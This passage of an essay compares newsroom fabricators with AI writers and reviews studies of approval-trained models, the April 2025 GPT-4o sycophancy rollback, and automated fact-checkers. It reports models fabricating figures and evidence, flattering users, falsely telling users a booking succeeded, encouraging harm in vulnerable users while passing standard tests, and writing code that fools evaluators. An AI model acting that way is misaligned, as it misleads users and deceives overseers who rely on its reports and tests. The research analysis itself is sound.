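The error is small by newsroom standards. Death tolls often rise after the first reports, so 80 could have turned out closer to the truth, but the model had no source for it. The example also shows a benefit of the training, since the correct version told readers more than the untrained model's post did. Perhaps the readers liked specific figures, much as Janet Cooke's editor was impressed by the eight-foot plaid sofa in her invented story, and the model learned to provide them whether or not they were right.

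### What the judge counted

The judge counted only one thing as disinformation: statistics and other quantities that did not appear in the model's prompt, which included the article. A post with an invented witness or a false quotation would have passed if it contained no new figures. The judge could also flag a correct number that came from outside the prompt. The experiment therefore measured one kind of unsupported claim, and can't show whether the training led to fabrications like those of Cooke or Stephen Glass.

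El and Zou checked the judge against human labels on 20 examples for each type of harm. For disinformation in news posts, the judge and the human agreed on 18. Twenty examples are too few to estimate how often the judge missed disinformation. If it overlooked an unsupported number in one of every 20 posts it passed, it would have missed about 50 posts, as many as it flagged in Qwen's worst result. For unsafe encouragement, the judge missed four of the ten examples that the human considered harmful.

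A more basic problem is the lack of a suitable control. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, so the results can't separate the effect of the audience's choices from the effect of fine-tuning a model on its own output. They could have trained another copy on posts picked at random. If that copy's error rate had risen just as much, the audience's choices would not have caused the increase.

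The models were also small, and nobody appears to have repeated the news experiment with much larger ones. El and Zou did fine-tune GPT-4o mini on social media posts, but they reported only its win rates, which barely changed. Greater ability may not solve the problem. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports that in a simulation of competing businesses run by AI models, 12.6 percent of 2,583 e-mails were misaligned, mostly because of false factual claims. More capable models were no less likely to send such e-mails. Nobody had trained these models to win an audience, so competition can produce false claims even without such training.

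### Sales, elections and the human test

The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions and speeches from candidates' biographies. Training raised the popularity of Llama's pitches by about 6 points, while the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28 percent to at most 2.60 percent. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the description did not mention the material. The judge used for news posts would not have counted an invented detail like this because it contains no number.

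Training on preferred pitches hardly made Qwen's pitches more popular, with an excess win rate of only 0.08 points. But its misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91 to 1.43 percent, or about five more pitches containing misrepresentation. If that increase is real, winning more customers can't explain it.

The election results were more consistent. Both models won more votes with both methods, gaining 2.4 to 4.9 points. The share of speeches with unsupported numbers rose from 5.70 to as much as 7.23 percent for Qwen and from 5.08 to 6.41 percent for Llama. Populist language, such as promises to "fight for the people", also became more common. When the readers were described by demographics, populist language still increased, but the share of speeches with unsupported numbers did not change on average.

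The paper's abstract pairs some figures that come from different models. It reports a 6.3 percent increase in sales alongside a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing. According to the paper's results, the sales figure comes from the Llama model trained on preferred pitches, whose misrepresentation rate rose by 5.7 percent. The 14.0 percent comes from the Llama model that also learned from reasons. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures all come from the same model.

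El and Zou tested sales pitches from one trained model, Llama, on real people. Participants compared pairs of descriptions for 49 products and said which would make them more likely to buy. They preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 percent, close to the result with simulated customers. The significance test treats the 925 choices as independent, although they came from only 38 people, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the test implies. El and Zou also didn't examine whether people preferred the pitches that contained false claims.

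No one tested the news posts on people, who may react to news differently from how a model predicts they will. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) compares real and simulated survey answers about believing and sharing misinformation, and finds that the simulated answers overstate the role of attitudes and ignore that of networks. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026), which trains models on real clicks from Upworthy's headline tests, also warns against trusting simulated readers. When two of Anthropic's models guessed which of two short videos a viewer had watched for longer, they were right 53.5 and 52.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for chance. But even a model trained on real viewing records reached only 56.2 percent on a larger set, so the task may have been too hard without more information about the viewer.

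El and Zou acknowledge that real readers, who could also know something about the event or look it up, might punish invented facts and reduce the problem. That seems plausible for a famous event, but few readers of a post about Quetta would have known the death toll.

### What the instruction to stay faithful achieved

All the models had instructions to stay faithful to their source, and El and Zou take the results as evidence that such safeguards are fragile. The instruction did not prevent Qwen's increase, and nothing in the training rewarded the model for obeying it. If a post with an invented number won, the model learned to write more posts like it, even though the prompt asked for the facts.

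But El and Zou did not run the experiment without the instruction, so they can't tell how many inventions it prevented. Even in Qwen's worst result, the judge found unsupported numbers in fewer than 5 percent of posts. An instruction can also make a difference where training doesn't work against it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Models with permission to lie could substantially raise people's belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it, but requiring the models to be truthful limited their ability to raise it.

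*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) later examined what happens to instructions during training, using criminal trials held at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. One model played the prosecutor and tried to persuade a second model, the juror, to convict. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, so a checker could spot fabrications by comparing each claim with the list, much as one could compare El and Zou's posts with the article.

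The reward was the change in the juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted. With a juror who started at 10 percent, a 4-billion-parameter model raised that belief by an average of 49 points before training and 86 points after 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Its fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The effect was much larger than El and Zou found, probably in part because the training was more intensive and the juror was hard to persuade. Belief is also a different target from likes, since a reader can like a post without changing their mind.

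Some of the prosecutors received definitions of acceptable and unacceptable strategies. Before reinforcement learning, the definitions reduced the number of unacceptable strategies per trial by 6.2 percent for the 4-billion-parameter model and 13.8 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model. The benefit faded as training continued. The models' written reasoning showed that they could still identify the unacceptable strategies, but they used them anyway.

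### Adding a penalty for fabrication

Since an instruction that doesn't affect the reward can wear off, an obvious remedy is to put the rule into the reward. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each type of unacceptable strategy in a trial. Leaving out a small term for correct formatting, the reward became

(final belief − initial belief) − 0.3 × (number of unacceptable strategies)

with belief measured from 0 to 1. They also tried fine-tuning the models first on clean examples, meaning trials in which GPT-5.4 mini had argued without any unacceptable strategies.

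| Measure | Change in unacceptable strategies, 4B model | 8B model | Change in persuasion, 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | −56.7% | −55.3% | +27.3% | +26.0% |
| Clean examples, then penalty | −72.1% | −60.5% | +31.0% | +48.5% |

The penalty worked mostly by reducing coercion, such as pressing the juror to update their belief. Distortion, which includes fabrication, was harder to reduce. The penalty also reduced the gain in persuasion. Without it, training had raised persuasion by about 76 percent for the smaller model and 132 percent for the larger one.

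The form of the penalty may help explain this. It subtracts 0.3 if the prosecutor fabricates at all, however many claims it invents, so a prosecutor that has made up one witness can add five more without further penalty. Even a single type of violation still increases the prosecutor's reward if it raises the juror's belief by more than 0.3. Penalizing each fabricated claim might work better, but Wei and colleagues did not test that.

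The same AI model played the juror, applied the penalty and measured the final results. A prosecutor could have learned to fabricate in ways that model does not recognise rather than to fabricate less, and the final measurement would not have revealed this. A separate judge, or people checking a sample of trials against the evidence, would have made the result more convincing.

Wei and colleagues also tried teaching the prosecutor to recognise fabrication. It learned to do so almost perfectly, but used about as many unacceptable strategies as before. Without this teaching, persuasion training had made the models worse at recognising fabricated claims, especially when they played the prosecutor. So asking a trained model to confirm its own statements would have become less useful as training went on, and even a model that could identify its false statements might have kept making them.

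Rewarding a model for true statements can encourage padding, much as paying reporters for every verified fact would probably lengthen their articles. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examines a reward based on how many of a response's claims have support. The reward rises when the model adds claims that are true but irrelevant to the question, and such filler appeared in about two-fifths of the long responses.

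Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, combine an engagement score with a penalty for clickbait and a requirement to preserve the article's meaning. The clickbait penalty comes from a model trained on exaggerated headlines written by another language model. The penalty can discourage a sensational tone, but a calm headline can still be false, so the requirement to preserve the article's meaning has to guard against invented claims.

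### Training on real people's responses

The largest study of accuracy under this kind of optimisation is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models and measured how far the participants' opinions moved. They trained a reward model on 56,283 of the conversations to predict changes in belief. At each turn, the writing model produced at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

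They tested this on Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. On average, it made the conversations 2.32 points more persuasive, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 points. An AI fact-checker rated the claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. This is better evidence of a loss of accuracy than El and Zou's, because it covers all checkable claims and the participants were real people, though the loss was small.

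By contrast, training the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 points and did not clearly change persuasiveness. This method resembles El and Zou's training on preferred posts, so learning from winning examples doesn't always make a model less accurate, and good examples can teach accuracy as well as style.

Conversations were more persuasive when they contained more factual claims, and models that made more claims tended to get more of them wrong. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* suggests that a model that keeps adding claims may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker ones. But the false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the 405-billion-parameter model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

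In the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues found most persuasive, a conversation contained 22.1 checkable claims on average, of which 29.7 percent were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0 percent overall. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one. An audit that examined a fixed number of claims from each conversation would show the higher error rate but might not show how many more inaccurate claims people received.

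In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) came closer to rewarding engagement and approval. They trained a reward model on votes for about 400,000 Reddit comments, then used it to fine-tune two versions of each of six models, which ranged from 70 million to 8 billion parameters. One version was fine-tuned on Reddit conversations and the other on ordinary chatbot conversations. Both versions, including the one fine-tuned without Reddit comments, became less truthful on a test of common misconceptions. Scott and Roberts conclude that the reward caused the decline, not the noisy text on Reddit.

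The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment did not include a comparison model trained with an unrelated reward, so reinforcement learning in general might have caused some of the decline. The test also measures whether a model repeats popular myths, which is different from inventing an interview. The models that practised on ordinary conversations did produce less toxic text on average.

Meta's ad-writing model, AdLlama, learned from real clicks on a much larger scale. Jiang and colleagues report that advertisers who had it got more clicks and created 18.5 percent more versions of their ads, but the published results don't include a measure of accuracy. Advertisers had to select each version before it ran, so they could use their knowledge of the product to reject false claims, but they also stood to gain from the clicks. Jiang and colleagues suggest training future models on the results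 of ads AdLlama has already written. If an advertiser approved an ad with an invented selling point and it attracted clicks, the next model would learn from it.

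## GPT-4o in April 2025: a model that pleased its users and passed its tests

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI had trained it partly on approval from ChatGPT's real users, who numbered about 500 million a week. Many users immediately complained that it flattered them absurdly, and OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

OpenAI published a short explanation the next day, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a longer one on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Both are the company's account of its own mistake. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for The New York Times, and their article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, adds to OpenAI's accounts and in places contradicts them.

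### What the update changed

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses.

OpenAI already used several rewards in reinforcement learning, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. Adding a new reward reduces the relative weight of the others. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

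A small shift in weight can be enough to reverse what training favours. Suppose that flattering the user costs a response 0.2 points on the main reward and gains it 0.5 points on the thumbs. If the thumbs have weight *w* and the main reward has weight 1 − *w*, flattery changes the total by

0.5*w* − 0.2(1 − *w*) = 0.7*w* − 0.2

Flattery lowers the total reward when *w* is below about 0.29 and raises it when *w* is higher, although the main reward penalises flattery as much as before. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI has not published its weights.

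The company called its explanation an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually, and the published accounts don't show how much sycophancy each one added. Employees were more definite, telling Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training had put too much weight on the exchanges users liked.

### The tests and the testers

Before a launch, OpenAI ran the new model on fixed sets of prompts, checked it for safety, had experts talk to it, and tried it on a small number of users. The results of the fixed tests generally looked good, but none of the fixed tests used to approve launches measured sycophancy. The company's rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. The safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do.

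In the A/B test, some users got the new version while others kept the old one. OpenAI compared the two groups' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of responses, and how much they used ChatGPT. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the new version, which the company called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The trial was weak evidence that the model had improved, because it used some of the same signals as the training. If a model has learned to get more thumbs-up by flattering people, a count of thumbs-up will make it look better.

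The experts' informal conversations with the model, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", were the only test that picked up the problem. According to OpenAI, some testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a more specific warning. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. But if the employees are right, OpenAI described the warning as vaguer than it was.

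The company launched the update because users in the trial had liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, thought the company's biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and user trials over the experts.

Doubts about Jayson Blair did not reach the editors at The New York Times who needed to know about them. At OpenAI the decision-makers knew of the testers' doubts, but no rule let testers stop a launch on their judgement alone, so the decision-makers had to weigh a feeling against favourable numbers. The Sun's digital editor, by contrast, had overruled the software when it ranked Katy Perry above the pope.

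Some tester probably dislikes something about most updates, which makes OpenAI's choice easier to understand. A company that cancelled a launch whenever this happened would rarely release anything. But OpenAI could have delayed the launch for a day or two and asked the testers to turn their unease into a test, for example by giving the model obviously bad ideas and counting how many it praised.

### Four days in public

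Users soon did this themselves. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". The model also did more serious harm. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

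OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that this version, from late March, was also sycophantic, and chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. The company kept the late-March version because it did not want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

A warning had come in March, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT and said it understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The emails praised ChatGPT, and the people who sent them would presumably have given it a thumbs-up. A human reader could tell that such praise was a bad sign, but a reward based on thumbs-up ratings would have counted it as success.

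Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only about four days, so most of the cases probably involved other versions.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was testers' judgements and user trials looked good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, an optional early trial for volunteers, and notes on each update's known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

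### Where the comparison with a newsroom fails

The model's main fault was flattery, which is much easier for a reader to notice than fabrication. The evidence was on the user's screen, and anyone could recognise that a soggy cereal café was a bad idea without checking records from a registrar or tax board. Readers of "Jimmy's World", however, had no way to learn that Janet Cooke had invented the boy.

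The update's scale also helped expose the problem, because it reached ChatGPT's users within two days and they could compare what it told them. A newspaper's readers, by contrast, see one article by a fabricator among many by other people. OpenAI could go back to an earlier model, whereas editors who discover a fabricator have to check years of work.

Flattery is harder to notice when the user believes it. Someone proud of a bad business plan may take the model's praise as an honest assessment, and is then no more likely to object than the juries that honoured Claas Relotius. Flattery also becomes false information whenever the model agrees with a user who is wrong about a fact.

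### Raters who prefer agreement

Researchers had described the problem long before the update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user objected to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. The chatbots also gave warmer feedback on arguments that users said they liked.

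To find out whether human raters encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of responses that raters had already compared. GPT-4 labelled each pair for 23 features, such as which response was more truthful and which agreed more with the user. They then predicted raters' choices with the formula that reward models use, replacing the difference between the scores of responses A and B with

α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃

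Each φ is 1 if A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. Each α is how strongly raters favour that feature. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors of raters' choices. But raters also favoured truthful responses, and no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percent.

Sharma and colleagues also examined the preference model, or reward model, that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions. The preference model scored a response that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable response still scored higher 45 percent of the time. These agreeable responses were unusually persuasive, each the best of 4,096 attempts,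 so ordinary flattery would probably have won less often.

People did better, usually preferring the correction that came with an explanation, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These people were paid raters who did not necessarily hold the misconceptions themselves. A ChatGPT user pressing thumbs-up is often judging a response to their own opinion, which probably makes flattery more effective.

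Using the preference model for reinforcement learning increased some kinds of sycophancy, but using it to choose the best of up to 32 responses reduced others. Rewarding approval therefore creates some pressure towards flattery, which other parts of the reward can outweigh. This fits OpenAI's explanation that the update weakened its main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

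*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on approval and accuracy that is closer to the problem of fabricated reporting. The researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train small models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs. People then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and ten minutes to judge each program.

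| Task | Source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Model of people's judgements on similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Model of users' votes on a public chatbot site | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The evaluators were not making less effort, since those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests for it.

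The question-answering model already invented evidence before training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, its inventions were more convincing. In one case it made up statistics to support a wrong answer, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. Stephen Glass's colleagues at The New Republic also responded best to the parts of his stories that he made up.

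The evaluators could have checked the answers against the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens long, or perhaps 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read. They had only three minutes, so they had to rely partly on how convincing the argument sounded. The programmers relied on a few tests they wrote themselves, and the trained model's faulty programs could pass all of them.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. These models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This comparison, which El and Zou's experiment lacked, is good evidence that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

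The models were small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters, and evaluators with more time would have caught more errors. The reward for programs imitated how people check code instead of using their actual approval. Still, the result explains how a company could see approval rise and wrongly conclude that its model had improved. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who read a few sample outputs could be misled in the same way.

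### Models that targeted particular users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied almost exactly the reward that OpenAI added a few months later. They trained Meta's Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, over several rounds of conversation, feedback and training.

In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool failed. Users gave poor feedback when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and the chatbot learned to encourage them because they rewarded encouragement.

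Few real users would reward this, so the researchers reduced the share who did to 2 percent. The descriptions of these users included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving the other 98 percent suitable advice. It got the highest total reward by giving each group what that group liked.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. Reviewing randomly chosen conversations would be more likely to expose it. A sample of 50 conversations has a 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent, chance of including at least one of the vulnerable users, and a sample of 200 has about a 98 percent chance. The reviewer would still have to recognise the advice as harmful.

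Williams and colleagues tried two remedies:

- They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training. Even when these made up as much as three-quarters of the data, the harmful behaviour hardly decreased, but the model scored better on the standard tests.
- They used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, and it stopped the false claims about bookings. But the chatbot learned instead to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

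All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment can't show how often this happens in practice. But it does suggest that OpenAI was fortunate that the April update flattered people who disliked flattery, because they complained. A model that flattered only those who enjoyed it might have stayed in use much longer.

### How much sycophancy comes from approval?

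More recent work suggests that raters deserve less of the blame for sycophancy in general. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared how often raters chose the more agreeable response with how often they chose the less agreeable one in three preference datasets. The more agreeable response led by 10.6 points in the dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used, by 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots, and by only 1.5 points in a dataset designed to represent people from five countries.

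Much of that preference was harmless, because the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while the raters from five countries slightly favoured disagreement. Chatbot Arena's voters judged responses to their own prompts, so they are probably the closest of the three groups to ChatGPT users pressing a feedback button.

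Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. The models first learn to predict text, then to imitate example responses, and only then learn from preferences. The researchers used three common tests:

| Test | What counts as sycophantic | After predicting text | After imitating examples | Finished models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
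| SycEval | Giving up a correct answer when the user objects | 59.0–78.4% | 50.9–60.5% | 42.6–67.9% |
| Opinion test | Siding with the views the user has described | 71.4–72.1% | 79.6–91.8% | 91.7–93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | Validating the user, avoiding direct advice or accepting a doubtful premise | 41.2–52.9% | 74.5–83.9% | 74.0–86.8% |

The models were already about as sycophantic after training to imitate examples as they were at the end of training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

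*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for the earliest stage. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely gave up an answer when a user objected, but every model with further training did give up answers. The high SycEval scores at the earliest stage may partly reflect unstable answers, which a model might change whatever the user wrote. Both studies still suggest that a model can become sycophantic before it learns from anyone's approval.

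This is consistent with OpenAI's account of April 2025, because the open models learned from prepared preference datasets, while OpenAI added feedback from live users to a model that was already somewhat sycophantic. But it does mean that removing users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the reward would not have made GPT-4o frank.

### What has reduced it since

After April 2025, OpenAI began scoring responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and made the scores part of the reward in training GPT-5, which it released that August. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, sycophantic responses were 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among subscribers.

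The trials with real users are the better evidence, because a model can learn to satisfy the scoring method used to train it. But the trials would share some of this weakness if OpenAI measured them with a similar method. The card's section on sycophancy also doesn't specify what score would have stopped the launch, so it doesn't show whether the company had put its promised rule into practice. OpenAI did add more tests that October, including one for emotional reliance, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

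Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in about 38,000 real conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude what to do in their lives. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports sycophancy in 9 percent of them, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. The rate was twice as high when the user pushed back against Claude's view.

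Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations about relationships in which users pushed back, and had Claude grade its own responses against the company's written principles. Claude Opus 4.7, which was trained this way, was sycophantic about half as often on relationship questions as Opus 4.6. Anthropic notes that many other things changed between the two models, so it cannot attribute the improvement to this training. Both companies have released newer models since.

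No single figure describes how sycophantic chatbots are in 2026, because the tests measure different things. The finished models in Yang and colleagues' study scored between 43 and 94 percent depending on the test. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identified five main ways of measuring sycophancy and found that researchers did not examine whether people perceived the responses as sycophantic. Some tests count agreement as a fault even when the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues corrected for this by labelling whether each user's claim was valid. In their tests of 14 models, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 points when a profile of the user appeared just before the question. OpenAI had noticed that ChatGPT's memory made sycophancy worse in some cases.

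Results can differ even for the same model, depending on how it is accessed. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares four chatbots through their ordinary apps and through the interfaces that developers use. A researcher who tests only the developer version may therefore misjudge how much sycophancy most people see.

OpenAI still faces commercial pressure. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 percent by year's end. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on both sycophancy and user retention in June 2026.

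### The case for user feedback

Developers should still pay attention to their users. OpenAI's prepared tests missed the problem and its experts noticed it only vaguely, but the public identified it within a weekend. As OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. No company can anticipate everything that hundreds of millions of people will ask.

Feedback is most useful when somebody investigates it. OpenAI could learn from a complaint about a soggy cereal café what the model had done and why it was a problem, but a thumbs-down records only that somebody was displeased. Anthropic made fuller use of feedback when it tested Opus 4.7. It chose real conversations that users had submitted through the feedback button and in which earlier models had been sycophantic, then checked whether the new model could change course partway through.

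Complaints still come mainly from people who notice a problem and mind it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, with serious distortion of beliefs possible in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than usual, so a company that relied on complaints could miss these problems.

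## Which newsroom safeguards carry over to AI writers

Each of the four reporters lost their job after someone obtained evidence outside the reporter's control, such as a registrar's records or the original of a forged e-mail. Audits, complaints, outside scrutiny and the threat of dismissal might have ended the fabrication earlier, but newsrooms lacked these safeguards or used them badly. All of them change when the writer is a language model. There may be far more evidence to check or none at all, the text may have only one reader, and the threat of dismissal does not apply.

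### Checking claims against documents

Much of what an AI writer produces should be easier to check than a reporter's interview, because it comes from documents that other people can open. But models add unsupported claims even when they are given the document. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 ranking in which Vectara measured how often models hallucinate when summarising documents. For the latest models from four leading developers, including Google, the rates ranged from 6.5 to 19.2 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Argon rarely guesses at facts it does not know, but still hallucinated in 12.1 percent of summaries, compared with 7.0 percent for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

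Adding citations does not solve this. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises a study of seven models by Wu and colleagues, who found that 50 to 90 percent of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even with web search, about 30 percent of GPT-4o's individual statements lacked support.

Software can compare each claim with its source. Hobbs and Hinson tested such checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a public collection of 29,320 claims that people labelled as supported or unsupported by a given document. The usual score is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it catches. The best checkers, including one built by Hobbs and Hinson's company, score about 79.5 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

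Two commercial checkers, each used alone, accepted about 89 percent of the supported claims and caught about 67 percent of the unsupported ones. If a model wrote 1,000 claims, 100 of them unsupported, a checker with those rates would flag 67 of the unsupported claims and 99 supported ones, so about six in ten flags would be false alarms. The other 33 unsupported claims would make up about 4 percent of the claims that passed, compared with 10 percent before the check. That is an improvement, but an editor still could not print everything that passed.

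News articles seem to be harder for checkers than most material. The six checkers with the highest overall averages scored only 63.9 to 67.8 percent when comparing summaries with full-length news articles. Hobbs and Hinson's system, which combines three models, reached 76.5 percent.

Checkers are much more reliable when they agree. The two commercial checkers both confidently accepted about a fifth of the claims, and 98.7 percent of those verdicts were right. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports a similar result for numbers in papers written by AI research agents. A rule-based program accepted just over half of the numbers that people could trace to their origin. A language model accepted 97 percent of them, but also some that nobody could trace. Of the 52 numbers that both accepted, 51 were traceable.

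A person can then concentrate on the claims the checkers disagree about. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an expert who did not know an automatic checker's verdicts reviewed 100 claims it had accepted and found five errors. Of the 11 claims that a second AI judge had disputed, 3 were wrong (27.3 percent), compared with 2 of the 89 chosen at random (2.2 percent). With so few errors the exact ratio is uncertain, but the difference is large. Weighted to represent all 14,274 accepted claims, the error rate was about 3.2 percent. All five errors were slightly wrong details, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170, and none was an invention.

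Automated checkers also tend to be lenient. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared researchers with an AI judge on whether the cited sources fully supported claims in generated reports. The researchers and the AI judge agreed 69 percent of the time, and in 85 percent of the disagreements, the AI judge accepted a claim that the researcher rejected. Some of the claims were hard to understand, and agreement rose to 75 percent without the system that produced the most confusing ones.

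Exact quotations are the easiest claims to check, because a computer can search the source for the words. Such a search would have exposed the invented passages that Steven Rosenbaum attributed to Lisa Feldman Barrett's book, provided the publisher had a digital copy. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes a stricter rule, which was applied to the paper itself. It could not be published until every quantitative claim had a verbatim supporting quote from the source. Five of the 15 claims in the first draft failed, one because the source contradicted it and four because they were broader than the evidence.

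### Claims about events that nobody recorded

None of these checkers could have exposed Janet Cooke, because they compare claims with documents, and the only document about Jimmy was her article.

Editors have to take some eyewitness reporting on trust, because the reporter may be the only person who was there and is willing to talk. An AI writer was not there, so if it describes a conversation in a hotel room, the description came from a document, a recording, a user or another person's notes, or else the model made it up. An editor can therefore require a source for every scene and cut those without one. This rule would eliminate a lot of honest work by reporters, but it would cut little honest work from an AI writer, since even a model that conducts interviews can keep the recordings.

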